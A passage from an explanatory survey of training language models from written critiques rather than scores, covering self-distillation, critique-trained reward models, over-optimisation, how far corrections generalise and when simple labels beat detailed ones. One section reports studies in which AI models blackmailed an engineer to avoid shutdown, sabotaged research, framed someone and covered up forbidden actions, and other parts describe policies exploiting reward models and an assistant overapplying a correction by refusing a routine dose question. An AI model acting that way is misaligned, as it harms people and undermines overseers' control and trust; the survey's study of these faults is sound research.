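| AIME24 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
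| WritingBench (writing, out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The maths rows are for models trained on the DeepMath dataset. With another training set, both new methods again scored higher by a few points.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary two-answer training, which also had critiques and second answers to learn from. On two of the puzzles, it did no better than training on scores, so having the critiques wasn't enough. The new methods were more than twice as accurate on those puzzles. On Binary Matrix, ordinary two-answer training did almost as well as the new methods. The gains in maths are much smaller, perhaps because the test problems differed more from the training problems.

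The critic in these experiments was Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times the size of the learner. It very likely knew how to solve many of the problems the learner got wrong, and its critiques could pass on some of that knowledge. The models trained on scores didn't get this help, so part of the advantage may come from the critic's knowledge. A pharmacist could also share expert knowledge, but wouldn't comment on every failed attempt in a long training run.

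Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They replaced each critique with a sentence that told the model only whether its previous answer was correct, and kept the rest of self-distillation the same. The full critiques led to better first answers on both tests. This is close to a direct comparison of a binary verdict with a comment, except that writing an explanation takes the critic much more effort than giving a verdict.

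### Re-reading the first answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published a similar idea at about the same time, and their version needs no second answer. The model reads the feedback f and then goes back over its first answer, working out how likely it would now be to write each word. The advantage of a possible word w at position t is

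$$A_t(w)=\log\frac{\pi(w\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(w\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Take the leaflet again, with the words "Take up to" already written. With invented probabilities:

| Next word | Before reading the comment | After reading it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 5% | −2.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | +1.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | −0.7 |

For words the comment doesn't affect, such as "tablets", the probability barely changes and the advantage is near zero. The comment therefore works as both an error mark on the 8 and an edit changing it to 4, without the pharmacist having to make either.

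On recent programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for training on scores. It needed a quarter as many attempts to match the final result of training on scores. The feedback came from a program that reported error messages and failed tests, so it was accurate and took up no one's time.

Criticism accounted for only part of the improvement, though, because the model also saw its own solution to a problem if it had already solved it in another attempt. In a slightly shorter run, accuracy was 48.3% with both the program's messages and the model's own solutions, 42.6% with the solutions alone, and 39.9% with the messages alone, which was no better than with scores.

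The method also depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. It was only slightly better than training on scores for small models, and it was worse for one with 1.5 billion parameters. In Song and colleagues' version, a model that misreads a critique will usually write a poor second answer, and the low score keeps it from learning the mistake. Hübotter and colleagues' version has no second answer to score, so the model is trained on its misreading.

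In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended these ideas to tasks without a right answer. They trained a model to act like a customer, a student or a fictional character, with another model as judge. They put first and second answers into one group with a shared average, which also lets the model keep learning when every second answer succeeds. The model averaged 0.726 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for training on scores, but did slightly worse on two of them.

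Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, show the model all its failed attempts at a request, along with their critiques, and have it write revisions. If nearly every first attempt failed, they add one successful revision to the training group. On three chat benchmarks, this method took less than half as many steps to match the final result of training on scores. But the model also writes a whole group of revisions at each step, so the reduction in the text it generates is probably much smaller. The critic was again Qwen3-235B.

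### Teaching the grader instead

Developers can also give criticism to the reward model. The policy then trains only on the reward model's scores, without the written comments, so training improves its first answers. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, found that reward models needed fewer human labels when given critiques written by language models. Newer work trains reward models to write their own critiques before choosing between two answers.

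In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that training such models only on pairwise preferences rewards a correct choice equally whether the reasoning behind it is sound or flawed. With only two options, a model will often pick the right answer for a bad reason. When the researchers compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written about the same answers, they found flawed reasoning behind 26% of correct choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small specialised reward model.

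Their remedy is a bonus for agreeing with the human critic:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{wrong choice}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{right choice, and the main points match the person's}\\ 1 & \text{right choice, but they don't match}\end{cases}$$

Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures the overlap. If the pharmacist preferred a leaflet because its dose was correct, a reward model that chose it but cited its clear headings would score 1, and one that chose it and cited the correct dose would score 1 + λ.

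A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model without the bonus. (Wang and colleagues report the higher average as 64.8%, but their seven individual scores don't average to that.) The difference was larger between the policies trained with these reward models. When four language models compared the policies' answers, the policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of the time and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't just rewarding length.

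This is the clearest evidence here that human criticism adds something to human preferences, because both reward models learned from the same pairs and labels, and only one had the critiques. But writing the critiques took extra time that the annotators could have used to label more pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which would have helped more.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques, which Wang and colleagues describe as expensive. When they added the bonus only for pairs with critiques and trained on labels for the rest, the result was worse than using labels for every pair. So they trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a critique, and updated it throughout the training. In a test on similar data, this did about as well as having human critiques for every pair. In a related approach, *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into reusable criteria for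 judging new answers, and reports improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

### Asking the expert again when the grader fails

A reward model that works well at first can become useless as training goes on. The policy finds outputs that score highly without being good, so the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use written feedback to repair the reward model each time:

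1. Train the policy on the reward model's scores, and stop around the point where real quality begins to fall.
2. Collect an expert's written judgements of the policy's latest outputs.
3. Update the reward model with those judgements, and carry on training.

They tried this on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. The reward model was a copy of the model in training. The experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, were larger models that wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100.

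The ceiling in each task was the result of training directly on the expert's scores for something like 100,000 outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton measure every other method by how much of that improvement it achieves:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{score before}}$$

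| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't, and graded with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| From a grading guide based on the expert's judgements | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements than the ceiling | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on fewer judgements | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
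| From fine-tuning on more judgements | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Each grading guide drew on only about ten of the expert's judgements. Most of the roughly 3,000 judgements in the story experiment were used to choose between guides and check for over-optimisation. The guides stopped helping after the first update, and for research plans they were no better than the unaided reward model. Fine-tuning was far more effective, but starting with too few examples made the reward model agree less with the expert. Even the smallest successful runs began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 in each round.

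Any reward model reduces the number of judgements needed from the expert, which is why ordinary RLHF uses one. The savings in the table therefore don't show that written criticism works better than scores. Showing that would require a comparison with a reward model trained only on the expert's scores.

Ye and Benton ran that test on the stories by training one reward model to reproduce the expert's full written judgements and another to predict only the scores, using the same number of judged stories for each. The policy over-optimised against the scores-only model within 200 steps in every round. Each update made that model agree with the expert again, but the policy soon exploited it again. The model trained on full judgements resisted over-optimisation much better, with 800 steps between updates, and recovered the whole gap.

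They also removed the scores and kept the written feedback. In their smallest story setting, this worked as well as keeping both. An expert who can explain what is wrong with a story but would struggle to give it a precise score could therefore still train a reward model.

The model trained on full judgements writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the scores-only model outputs a number directly, so some of the first model's robustness may come from the reasoning and not from what the expert wrote. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both reward models wrote critiques before choosing, and human criticism still helped, though less.

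Ye and Benton's results also come from one or two runs per method, and no human experts took part. Claude writes a long critique with every score, so the number of judgements is a fair measure of its effort. But people can often give a score much faster than they can explain it. Suppose a writing teacher needs 5 minutes to score a story and 20 to write a full critique. If training on critiques needed 20 times fewer judgements than training on scores, it would save four fifths of the teacher's time, but if it needed only 3 times fewer, it would take a third more time. At 20 minutes each, the 3,000 critiques for the smallest run would take 1,000 hours to write before training could begin.

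## How far does a correction in words reach?

The pharmacist's comment, "copy doses from the prescription, never from memory", states a rule but not where the rule stops. It presumably covers next week's leaflets. It may or may not cover a question about the usual dose of a painkiller, which no prescription can answer. A colleague would work this out from the purpose of the comment. A model has to make the same guess, and it can fail in four ways:

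| Failure | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Applies the correction too widely | Refuses to tell the pharmacist the usual adult dose of paracetamol without a prescription |
| Applies it only to the case at hand | Corrects this leaflet, then writes next week's dose from memory |
| Ignores it | Rewrites the leaflet in a friendlier tone and leaves the 8 |
| Obeys a mistaken correction | Changes a correct 4 to a 6 because the pharmacist misread the prescription |

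### Too widely

A user who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss probably still wants them in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pieces of feedback that, like this one, apply only in some contexts. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. When they put the feedback in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model and told it to apply the feedback only where relevant, its answers to requests where the feedback didn't apply also changed a great deal.

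Their remedy, C3PO, turns a single sentence of feedback into a training set that also covers cases where the feedback shouldn't apply. One of their examples is a user who wants only code, with no explanation, in answer to specific Python coding questions:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request where this feedback might matter and writes examples that fall within it, such as a request for a basic queue in Python.
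2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which resemble those requests but call for an ordinary answer. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The software adds unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers everything as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it then revises its answer to follow it.
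5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies, and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

The last step minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope})+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(\text{near misses})$$

The first term changes the model's behaviour, and the other two hold it in place by having the model imitate its own earlier answers. Stephan and colleagues measured how much more closely each method's answers followed the feedback than the original model's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4 judged most of the answers:

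| Method | Change where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus the original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the revised answers alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
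| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Most attempts to stop the model from overapplying the feedback also made it follow the feedback less where the feedback did apply. For example, asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted change but cut the wanted change from 0.68 to 0.40. C3PO achieved a much better trade-off. The two columns aren't directly comparable, though, because the second includes changes in either direction. A method that made the model's answers more erratic would score badly in that column even if the model never overapplied the feedback.

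The user in this method never specifies which requests the feedback applies to. GPT-4 sets that boundary when it generates the near misses, and the test requests came from the same process. The scores therefore measure how well the smaller model learned GPT-4's boundary, which may differ from the user's.

Real users also give more than one correction. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adjustment for each of two pieces of feedback and added them together, which worked almost as well as using each alone. They tried this with ten pairs, so it's unclear what would happen with fifty corrections, some of which conflict.

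Newer models are probably better at judging relevance than a small model from 2024, but developers still guard against this failure. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, adds several pages on using past chats and memories. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request.

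### Too narrowly, or not at all

By default, a correction in conversation applies too narrowly. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, telling a model that step 3 of its solution should divide by 2 instead of 4 doesn't help it solve the next problem. Some agents therefore store more general lessons, which they extract by comparing their successes with their failures.

A model can also read a correction and fail to act on it. In Scheurer and colleagues' study of summaries, about half of the revisions still had the main fault the annotator had pointed out. Those models were of the GPT-3 generation, but *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still often struggle to learn from corrections during a conversation. It cites earlier research suggesting that common training methods may even weaken this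 ability. One plausible reason is that these methods concentrate on single answers to complete questions, so a model gets little practice at being corrected.

Another study used 2,000 competition maths problems and the same kind of student-teacher conversation as Klissarov and colleagues. Training the student model with reinforcement learning worked much better than having it imitate successful conversations, and what it learned carried over from maths to programming and vice versa.

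The trained models also handled incomplete requests better. They made fewer premature attempts and asked for missing information more often, especially after an extra stage of training on questions. In that stage, the software replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. The chance of a replacement at turn t was 0.75^t, or 75% at the first turn and 32% at the fourth, so most of the questions came early. An assistant trained this way could ask the pharmacist whether the rule about doses also covers over-the-counter medicines.

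In these conversations, though, the teacher has the solution or the test results and is almost always right, so the student practices accepting corrections but hardly ever has to reject a bad one.

### When the correction is wrong

How readily a model should give way depends on how often it is right and how often the person is. Suppose the pharmacist objects to 90% of wrong doses and, through misreading, to 2% of correct ones. When the dose really is wrong, the pharmacist always supplies the right number. These are the results for 1,000 leaflets:

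| Doses the assistant gets right | Justified objections | Mistaken objections | Wrong leaflets if it always gives way | Wrong leaflets if it never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 19 | 24 | 50 |
| 99% | 9 | 20 | 21 | 10 |

Always deferring to the pharmacist halves the less accurate assistant's errors but doubles the more accurate one's, although the pharmacist is equally careful in both cases. So a developer can't solve the problem of ignored corrections just by making a model more compliant, particularly as models improve.

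An assistant that checks each objection can do better than either policy, and words can give it more to check than a bare edit does. If a person writes "The prescription says 6" instead of "Make it 6", the assistant can compare that claim with the prescription.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the updated Model Spec warns against optimising for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When the check fails, the model should raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. The assistant would point out that the prescription says 4 and ask whether the pharmacist still wants 6.

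Mistaken corrections do more harm when software stores them. Tayal and colleagues warn that bad entries in an agent's memory spread errors to later tasks, that good entries go out of date, and that attackers can plant false ones. If the assistant saved "the dose for this medicine is 6", one misreading would affect every patient who takes the medicine.

### Do reasons carry further than examples?

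Knowing the reason for a correction should help a model infer where the correction applies. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had earlier found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

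The researchers trained copies of the model on different texts and repeated the tests:

| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
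| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows come closest to testing reasons against examples. Both used training answers in which the AI faced the same kinds of dilemma and never took the harmful option. For one set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. These answers discussed ethics more, and training on them cut harmful choices far more than training on good behaviour alone.

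The last row is the most surprising. In those texts, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The AI only gave advice and never had to act, so the blackmail test was very different from anything in them. Yet they worked as well as a set of texts 28 times the size about situations like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated audit that was very different from both kinds of training, and the model trained on advice did best on it. Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on cases like the test can therefore make things worse in one respect, because the developer loses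 a warning sign while most of the fault remains.

It's less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, harmful choices fell only from 22% to 19%, so the advice format alone did very little. The rewriting may have improved what the answers recommended as well as how they explained it.

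*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more cleanly. It trained models on documents about a written specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. Examples are ambiguous in the same way as the pharmacist's edit from 8 to 4, and an explanation can determine which lesson the model learns from them.

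All of these experiments tested training material, not live human feedback. Language models wrote the texts, in some cases tens of thousands of them, from principles that people had already written. The results suggest that a developer who turns a correction into training data should include the reason for it, but they don't show how widely a single comment from a pharmacist would affect a model's behavior.

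They also do not show that such training generalises reliably. Writing for another Anthropic team in December 2026, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, but Lindsey still lists recent misbehaviour by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training material generalises further than other material is compatible with Lindsey's broader judgement that training still often does not generalise far enough.

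*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers had already described these faults well enough to build public benchmarks for them. Poor generalisation is probably most common, and hardest to notice, for faults that nobody has built a test for.

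### Correcting the rule itself

A person can also correct a written rule directly. Some methods already turn other kinds of feedback into written rules, such as CIPHER's descriptions of users' preferences and Ye and Benton's grading guides. A tool for critiques could do the same. When the pharmacist writes "this should be 4, like the prescription", the software would propose the rule "copy doses from the prescription", which the pharmacist could narrow or reword before it takes effect.

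Developers can also recover rules from pairwise preferences. A language model reads many pairs, proposes principles that would explain the choices, and keeps those that best predict choices it hasn't seen. The choices are still ambiguous, so the list might include both "prefer correct doses" and "prefer short leaflets". But a pharmacist who sees both rules in writing can delete the second, whereas the same bias inside a reward model could go unnoticed.

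The simplest way to give the model the approved rule is to put it in every prompt. The alternative is to train the model to follow the rule without seeing it, as in the "imitating the revised answers" approach from the C3PO comparison. This saves space in the prompt, but removing the rule later takes more training, whereas a user can delete it from a prompt in seconds.

OpenAI's Model Spec applies the idea to an entire product, in effect relying on purposes to reach further than specific rules. The October 2026 revision organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed rules about style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their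 instructions don't cover.

Not everyone can correct every rule. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz noticed that the revision moved the principle on controlling and communicating an action's side effects from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can override. This may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. But this kind of correction would be almost impossible to make through verdicts on outputs, because it changes who may overrule the model but not its default behaviour.

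Changing the document doesn't by itself change the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them the values. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Such examples don't show a model, or a reader, what to do in a hard case. C3PO uses near misses for this reason, since a boundary is easiest to learn from cases close to it.

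The main advantage of editing a rule is reach. The pharmacist can correct leaflets that nobody has written yet, include exceptions and a reason, and let colleagues read the rule and object to it. But the pharmacist no longer sees the results. If a doctor mistakenly writes 40 instead of 4 on a prescription, an assistant that follows the rule would copy the 40, while any pharmacist who read the leaflet would reject it. People can often recognise a bad case that they wouldn't have thought to exclude when writing a rule.

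Mistakes in rules also don't average out, whereas a careless approval or rejection is one label among thousands and the others can outweigh it. If a rule gives the wrong result for 2% of leaflets, those leaflets are all wrong for the same reason, and the rule's author may never see any of them.

To recover some of what the pharmacist loses, software could generate near misses, as C3PO does, and show a few to the pharmacist instead of letting GPT-4 decide whether the rule should apply. These might include a medicine sold without a prescription, a dose the doctor has since changed by phone, and a prescription for 40 tablets a day. The pharmacist would only have to click yes or no for each one.

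## When do simple labels beat detailed ones?

A pharmacist can click yes or no on dozens of short examples in the time it takes to write a few careful comments, so a developer can collect enough clicks for correct answers to outnumber careless mistakes. Clicks are also easy to combine, because ten pharmacists' votes only need counting, whereas somebody has to read and reconcile ten comments.

Even when nobody makes mistakes, enough simple comparisons can narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations do. But demonstrations did best with only five pieces of feedback in a test in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, so a developer who can collect only a handful of labels has more reason to choose detailed ones.

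Detailed labels sometimes produce worse results than simple ones, even when they take no longer to collect. The discussion so far has assumed that detail is useful and that its only drawback is the extra time.

### When grades only add noise

Suppose people compare two leaflets and also grade the difference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 4 for "much better". The simplest way to rank the leaflets is to add up the grades, counting them as positive for one leaflet and negative for the other. A developer could also drop the grades and count every answer as +1 or −1. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that, in their model, dropping the grades makes a wrong ranking less likely if there are enough answers.

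In that model, the chance of answer k (a grade with a plus or minus sign) is

$$P(Y=k)\propto e^{\,\varphi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)+\psi(k)}$$

Here γ is the true difference in quality, φ determines how much that difference affects people's choices, and ψ determines how common each grade is. γ appears only next to the sign of k, so it affects which leaflet people pick but not how strongly they say they prefer it.

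The signal-to-noise ratio of a set of answers is the square of their average divided by their variance. Let m be the share of people who pick the better leaflet minus the share who pick the worse one, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio of the grades without their signs. Then

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{binary}}=\frac{m^2}{1-m^2},\qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{graded}}=\frac{m^2}{1-m^2+1/S}$$

The extra 1/S is noise from the grades. Half the signal-to-noise ratio means twice as many answers for the same reliability.

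For an invented example, suppose 60% of people pick the better leaflet, so m is 0.2. Whichever leaflet they pick, 80% of them give a grade of 1 and 20% give a 4. One person who says "much better" about the wrong leaflet then cancels out four who say "slightly better" about the right one. The first two rows of this table compare the two ways of counting:

| What the developer adds up | Average | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Answers needed to be right 95% of the time |
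|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.042 | About 65 |
| Grades unrelated to quality | 0.32 | 3.90 | 0.026 | About 103 |
| Grades that tend to be higher for the better leaflet | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.131 | About 21 |

This is the worst possible mix of grades for a four-grade scale, and longer scales can perform worse. With eight grades, the worst mix would require 2.6 times as many answers as a plain count of choices.

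The main assumption fails in the last row, where 30% of the people who pick the better leaflet say "much better", compared with 5% of those who pick the worse one. The overall mix of grades is still 80% ones and 20% fours, but adding up the grades now takes a third as many answers as counting choices.

This assumption is hard to believe in general. Xu and colleagues motivate their model partly with data on winning margins in basketball. Under the model, a much stronger team wins more often than a slightly stronger one, but not by larger margins.

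The result also concerns only the order of the items, so it doesn't help a developer who needs to know how much better one item is than another, which is what the willingness-to-pay labels were for. It also depends on having enough answers. In simulations with two items, the plain count of choices did better only after the number of answers passed a threshold. Most importantly, the result applies to a method that simply adds up the grades. By the data-processing inequality, discarding data can't create information, so a method that recognised the grades as useless could ignore them and lose nothing.

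Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they worked out which one viewers preferred, first by adding up the differences in each viewer's ratings and then by counting how many viewers rated each film higher. They used each result to predict the preferences of viewers left out of the calculation. Counting was more accurate, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance. But they checked only whether the predictions matched which film each of these viewers rated higher, which favours counting because the film most viewers prefer can differ from the one with the higher average rating.

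### When grades carry information

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, assume nearly the opposite. They treat each grade as an estimate of how many people would prefer the answer, and assume these estimates are right on average. If so, finer grades make a reward model less likely to fit noise in its training data. In their experiments, reward models trained on five grades were more accurate than those trained on binary labels, including on unfamiliar kinds of data.

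Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one leaflet. Binary answers of 1 and 0 have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. On a five-step scale from 0 to 1, 60% of annotators might answer "the same" (0.5) and 40% "slightly better" (0.75). The average is still 0.6, but the variance is only 0.015, a sixteenth as large. For this to work, annotators need a fair idea of what other people would say. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

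A developer can check which assumption is closer to the truth. If pairs that split 90/10 also receive stronger grades than pairs that split 60/40, the grades contain information about quality. Otherwise, the developer may as well use buttons.

Collecting grades of preference strength is wasteful if training discards them. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators for four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as the same and dropped every pair with a weaker preference.

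Whether the grades help can also depend on how a developer combines them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand each answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with their family, on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method was to average the answers and pull the result towards a typical distribution. The other was to use a small neural network that had learned from earlier questions how the two groups' answers were related.

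| Scale | People the network needed to match averaging |
|---|---|
| Binary | About 17 for every 18 |
| 5 points | 44% fewer |
| 11 points | 54% fewer |

Averaging ignores much of the detail that a network can use. To estimate how many people would give a score of 2 or less, averaging just counts the people who did, so a 3 and a 5 count the same. A network can learn that one person rates everything harshly, so a 3 from that person suggests that others will score higher.

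The network also helped when the researchers only wanted to predict what share of people would favor each side, which is close to what a reward model learns from comparisons. For this task, it needed 29% fewer people with a five-point scale and 36% fewer with an eleven-point scale. So grades can improve even a prediction about which side people favor, if the method learns what each person means by their grades.

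Training the network takes extra labels, which reduces the savings. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 questions. Averaging 20 people's answers to each would take 200,000 labels. The network would need answers from 14 people per question, plus another 20 people's answers to 1,000 of the questions for training, for a total of 160,000 labels, or 20% fewer.

The saving could be smaller in practice, because annotators usually label different items and the network would have less information about each person's habits. The researchers also made the binary and five-point answers by simplifying the 11-point ones, so the experiment leaves out the main advantage of a button, which is that people can answer faster.

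### Detail about the wrong things

A detailed form can also include the wrong questions. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this with about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated their satisfaction with each image from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an overall score.

One reward model learned to predict the overall score directly. Others first predicted up to twelve detailed attributes, then combined them into an overall score. Eight of the twelve attributes were about the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny. The other four covered whether the objects, actions, descriptions and relations in the image matched the request.

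The direct model predicted new ratings better, even with the same number of images and no adjustment for the extra work that detailed labels take. But its advantage didn't carry over to choosing images. When people compared the images that each kind of model ranked highest, they preferred the direct model's 26% of the time and the detailed model's 25%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

AI models had supplied the detailed labels, which may not match what people find "captivating". To remove this problem, Collins and colleagues invented a score that depended only on whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding the other five attributes helped little, and a model that learned only those five did far worse than the direct model.

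Simple verdicts have an advantage over detailed forms because they reflect everything the person noticed, including faults that the form's designer never thought of. If a form for reviewing leaflets asks only about tone, length and layout, a pharmacist who notices the wrong dose has nowhere to record it. A rejection would at least count against the leaflet.

The detailed questions also took longer. People needed 53 seconds to choose between two images overall, and 186 seconds in total to compare them separately on the eight image attributes. Many of those separate answers gave almost no information. 99% of the time, people couldn't say which image was funnier, and 83% of the time they couldn't say which was more disturbing.

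### Six types of feedback in equal amounts

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six types of feedback on ten tasks. Six tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, such as a walking figure and a swimmer, one involved sweeping an object with a robot arm, and three involved driving in different kinds of traffic. The researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of each type of feedback, then trained an agent on its scores. All the feedback came from software with access to the true reward or to expert agents.

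| Type | What the simulated person gave |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | An expert's behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a given stretch |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

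Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did better on the swimming task. Comparisons are the standard choice, but other types of feedback matched or beat them on many tasks.

The researchers then added random errors at levels from 0.1 to 3. At level 0.5, the error in a ten-point rating had a standard deviation of 5 points before the software cut off values outside the scale. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons got worse faster. Moderate noise sometimes helped the final agent, especially when the feedback was corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise stopped the reward model from relying too much on nearly equal pairs.

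Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. For a simulated running animal, the average of the six reward models did as well as the best single type. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single type. In an earlier trial on the running task, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and combinations that included them tended to do worse. Adding a type of feedback can therefore worsen the result if that type is poor and the method weights all types equally.

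The descriptions in this experiment were numbers, each an average of the true reward over many similar moments, so their success doesn't show that people should write comments. A person would also find it hard to supply 10,000 of these numbers. The experiment gave each type of feedback the same number of labels, so a quick comparison counted as much as an expert demonstration. The ranking might be quite different if each type were given the same working time.

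### Choosing better pairs

A developer can also get more out of comparisons by choosing more carefully what people compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a March 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters in two main ways. In the ordinary method, the original model writes two answers to each request, and training starts only after all the labels are in. The new method works in small rounds:

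1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 64 requests.
2. A reward model with 100 small add-on networks predicts, for every possible pair of answers, which one the labeller would choose.
3. The software asks about the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. It updates the reward model and the language model with the 64 new labels, and starts again.

The networks can all treat a question as a close call without disagreeing with each other. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance for each answer, the label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it won't show which network is right. If half of them predict 90% for the first answer and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but the label gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

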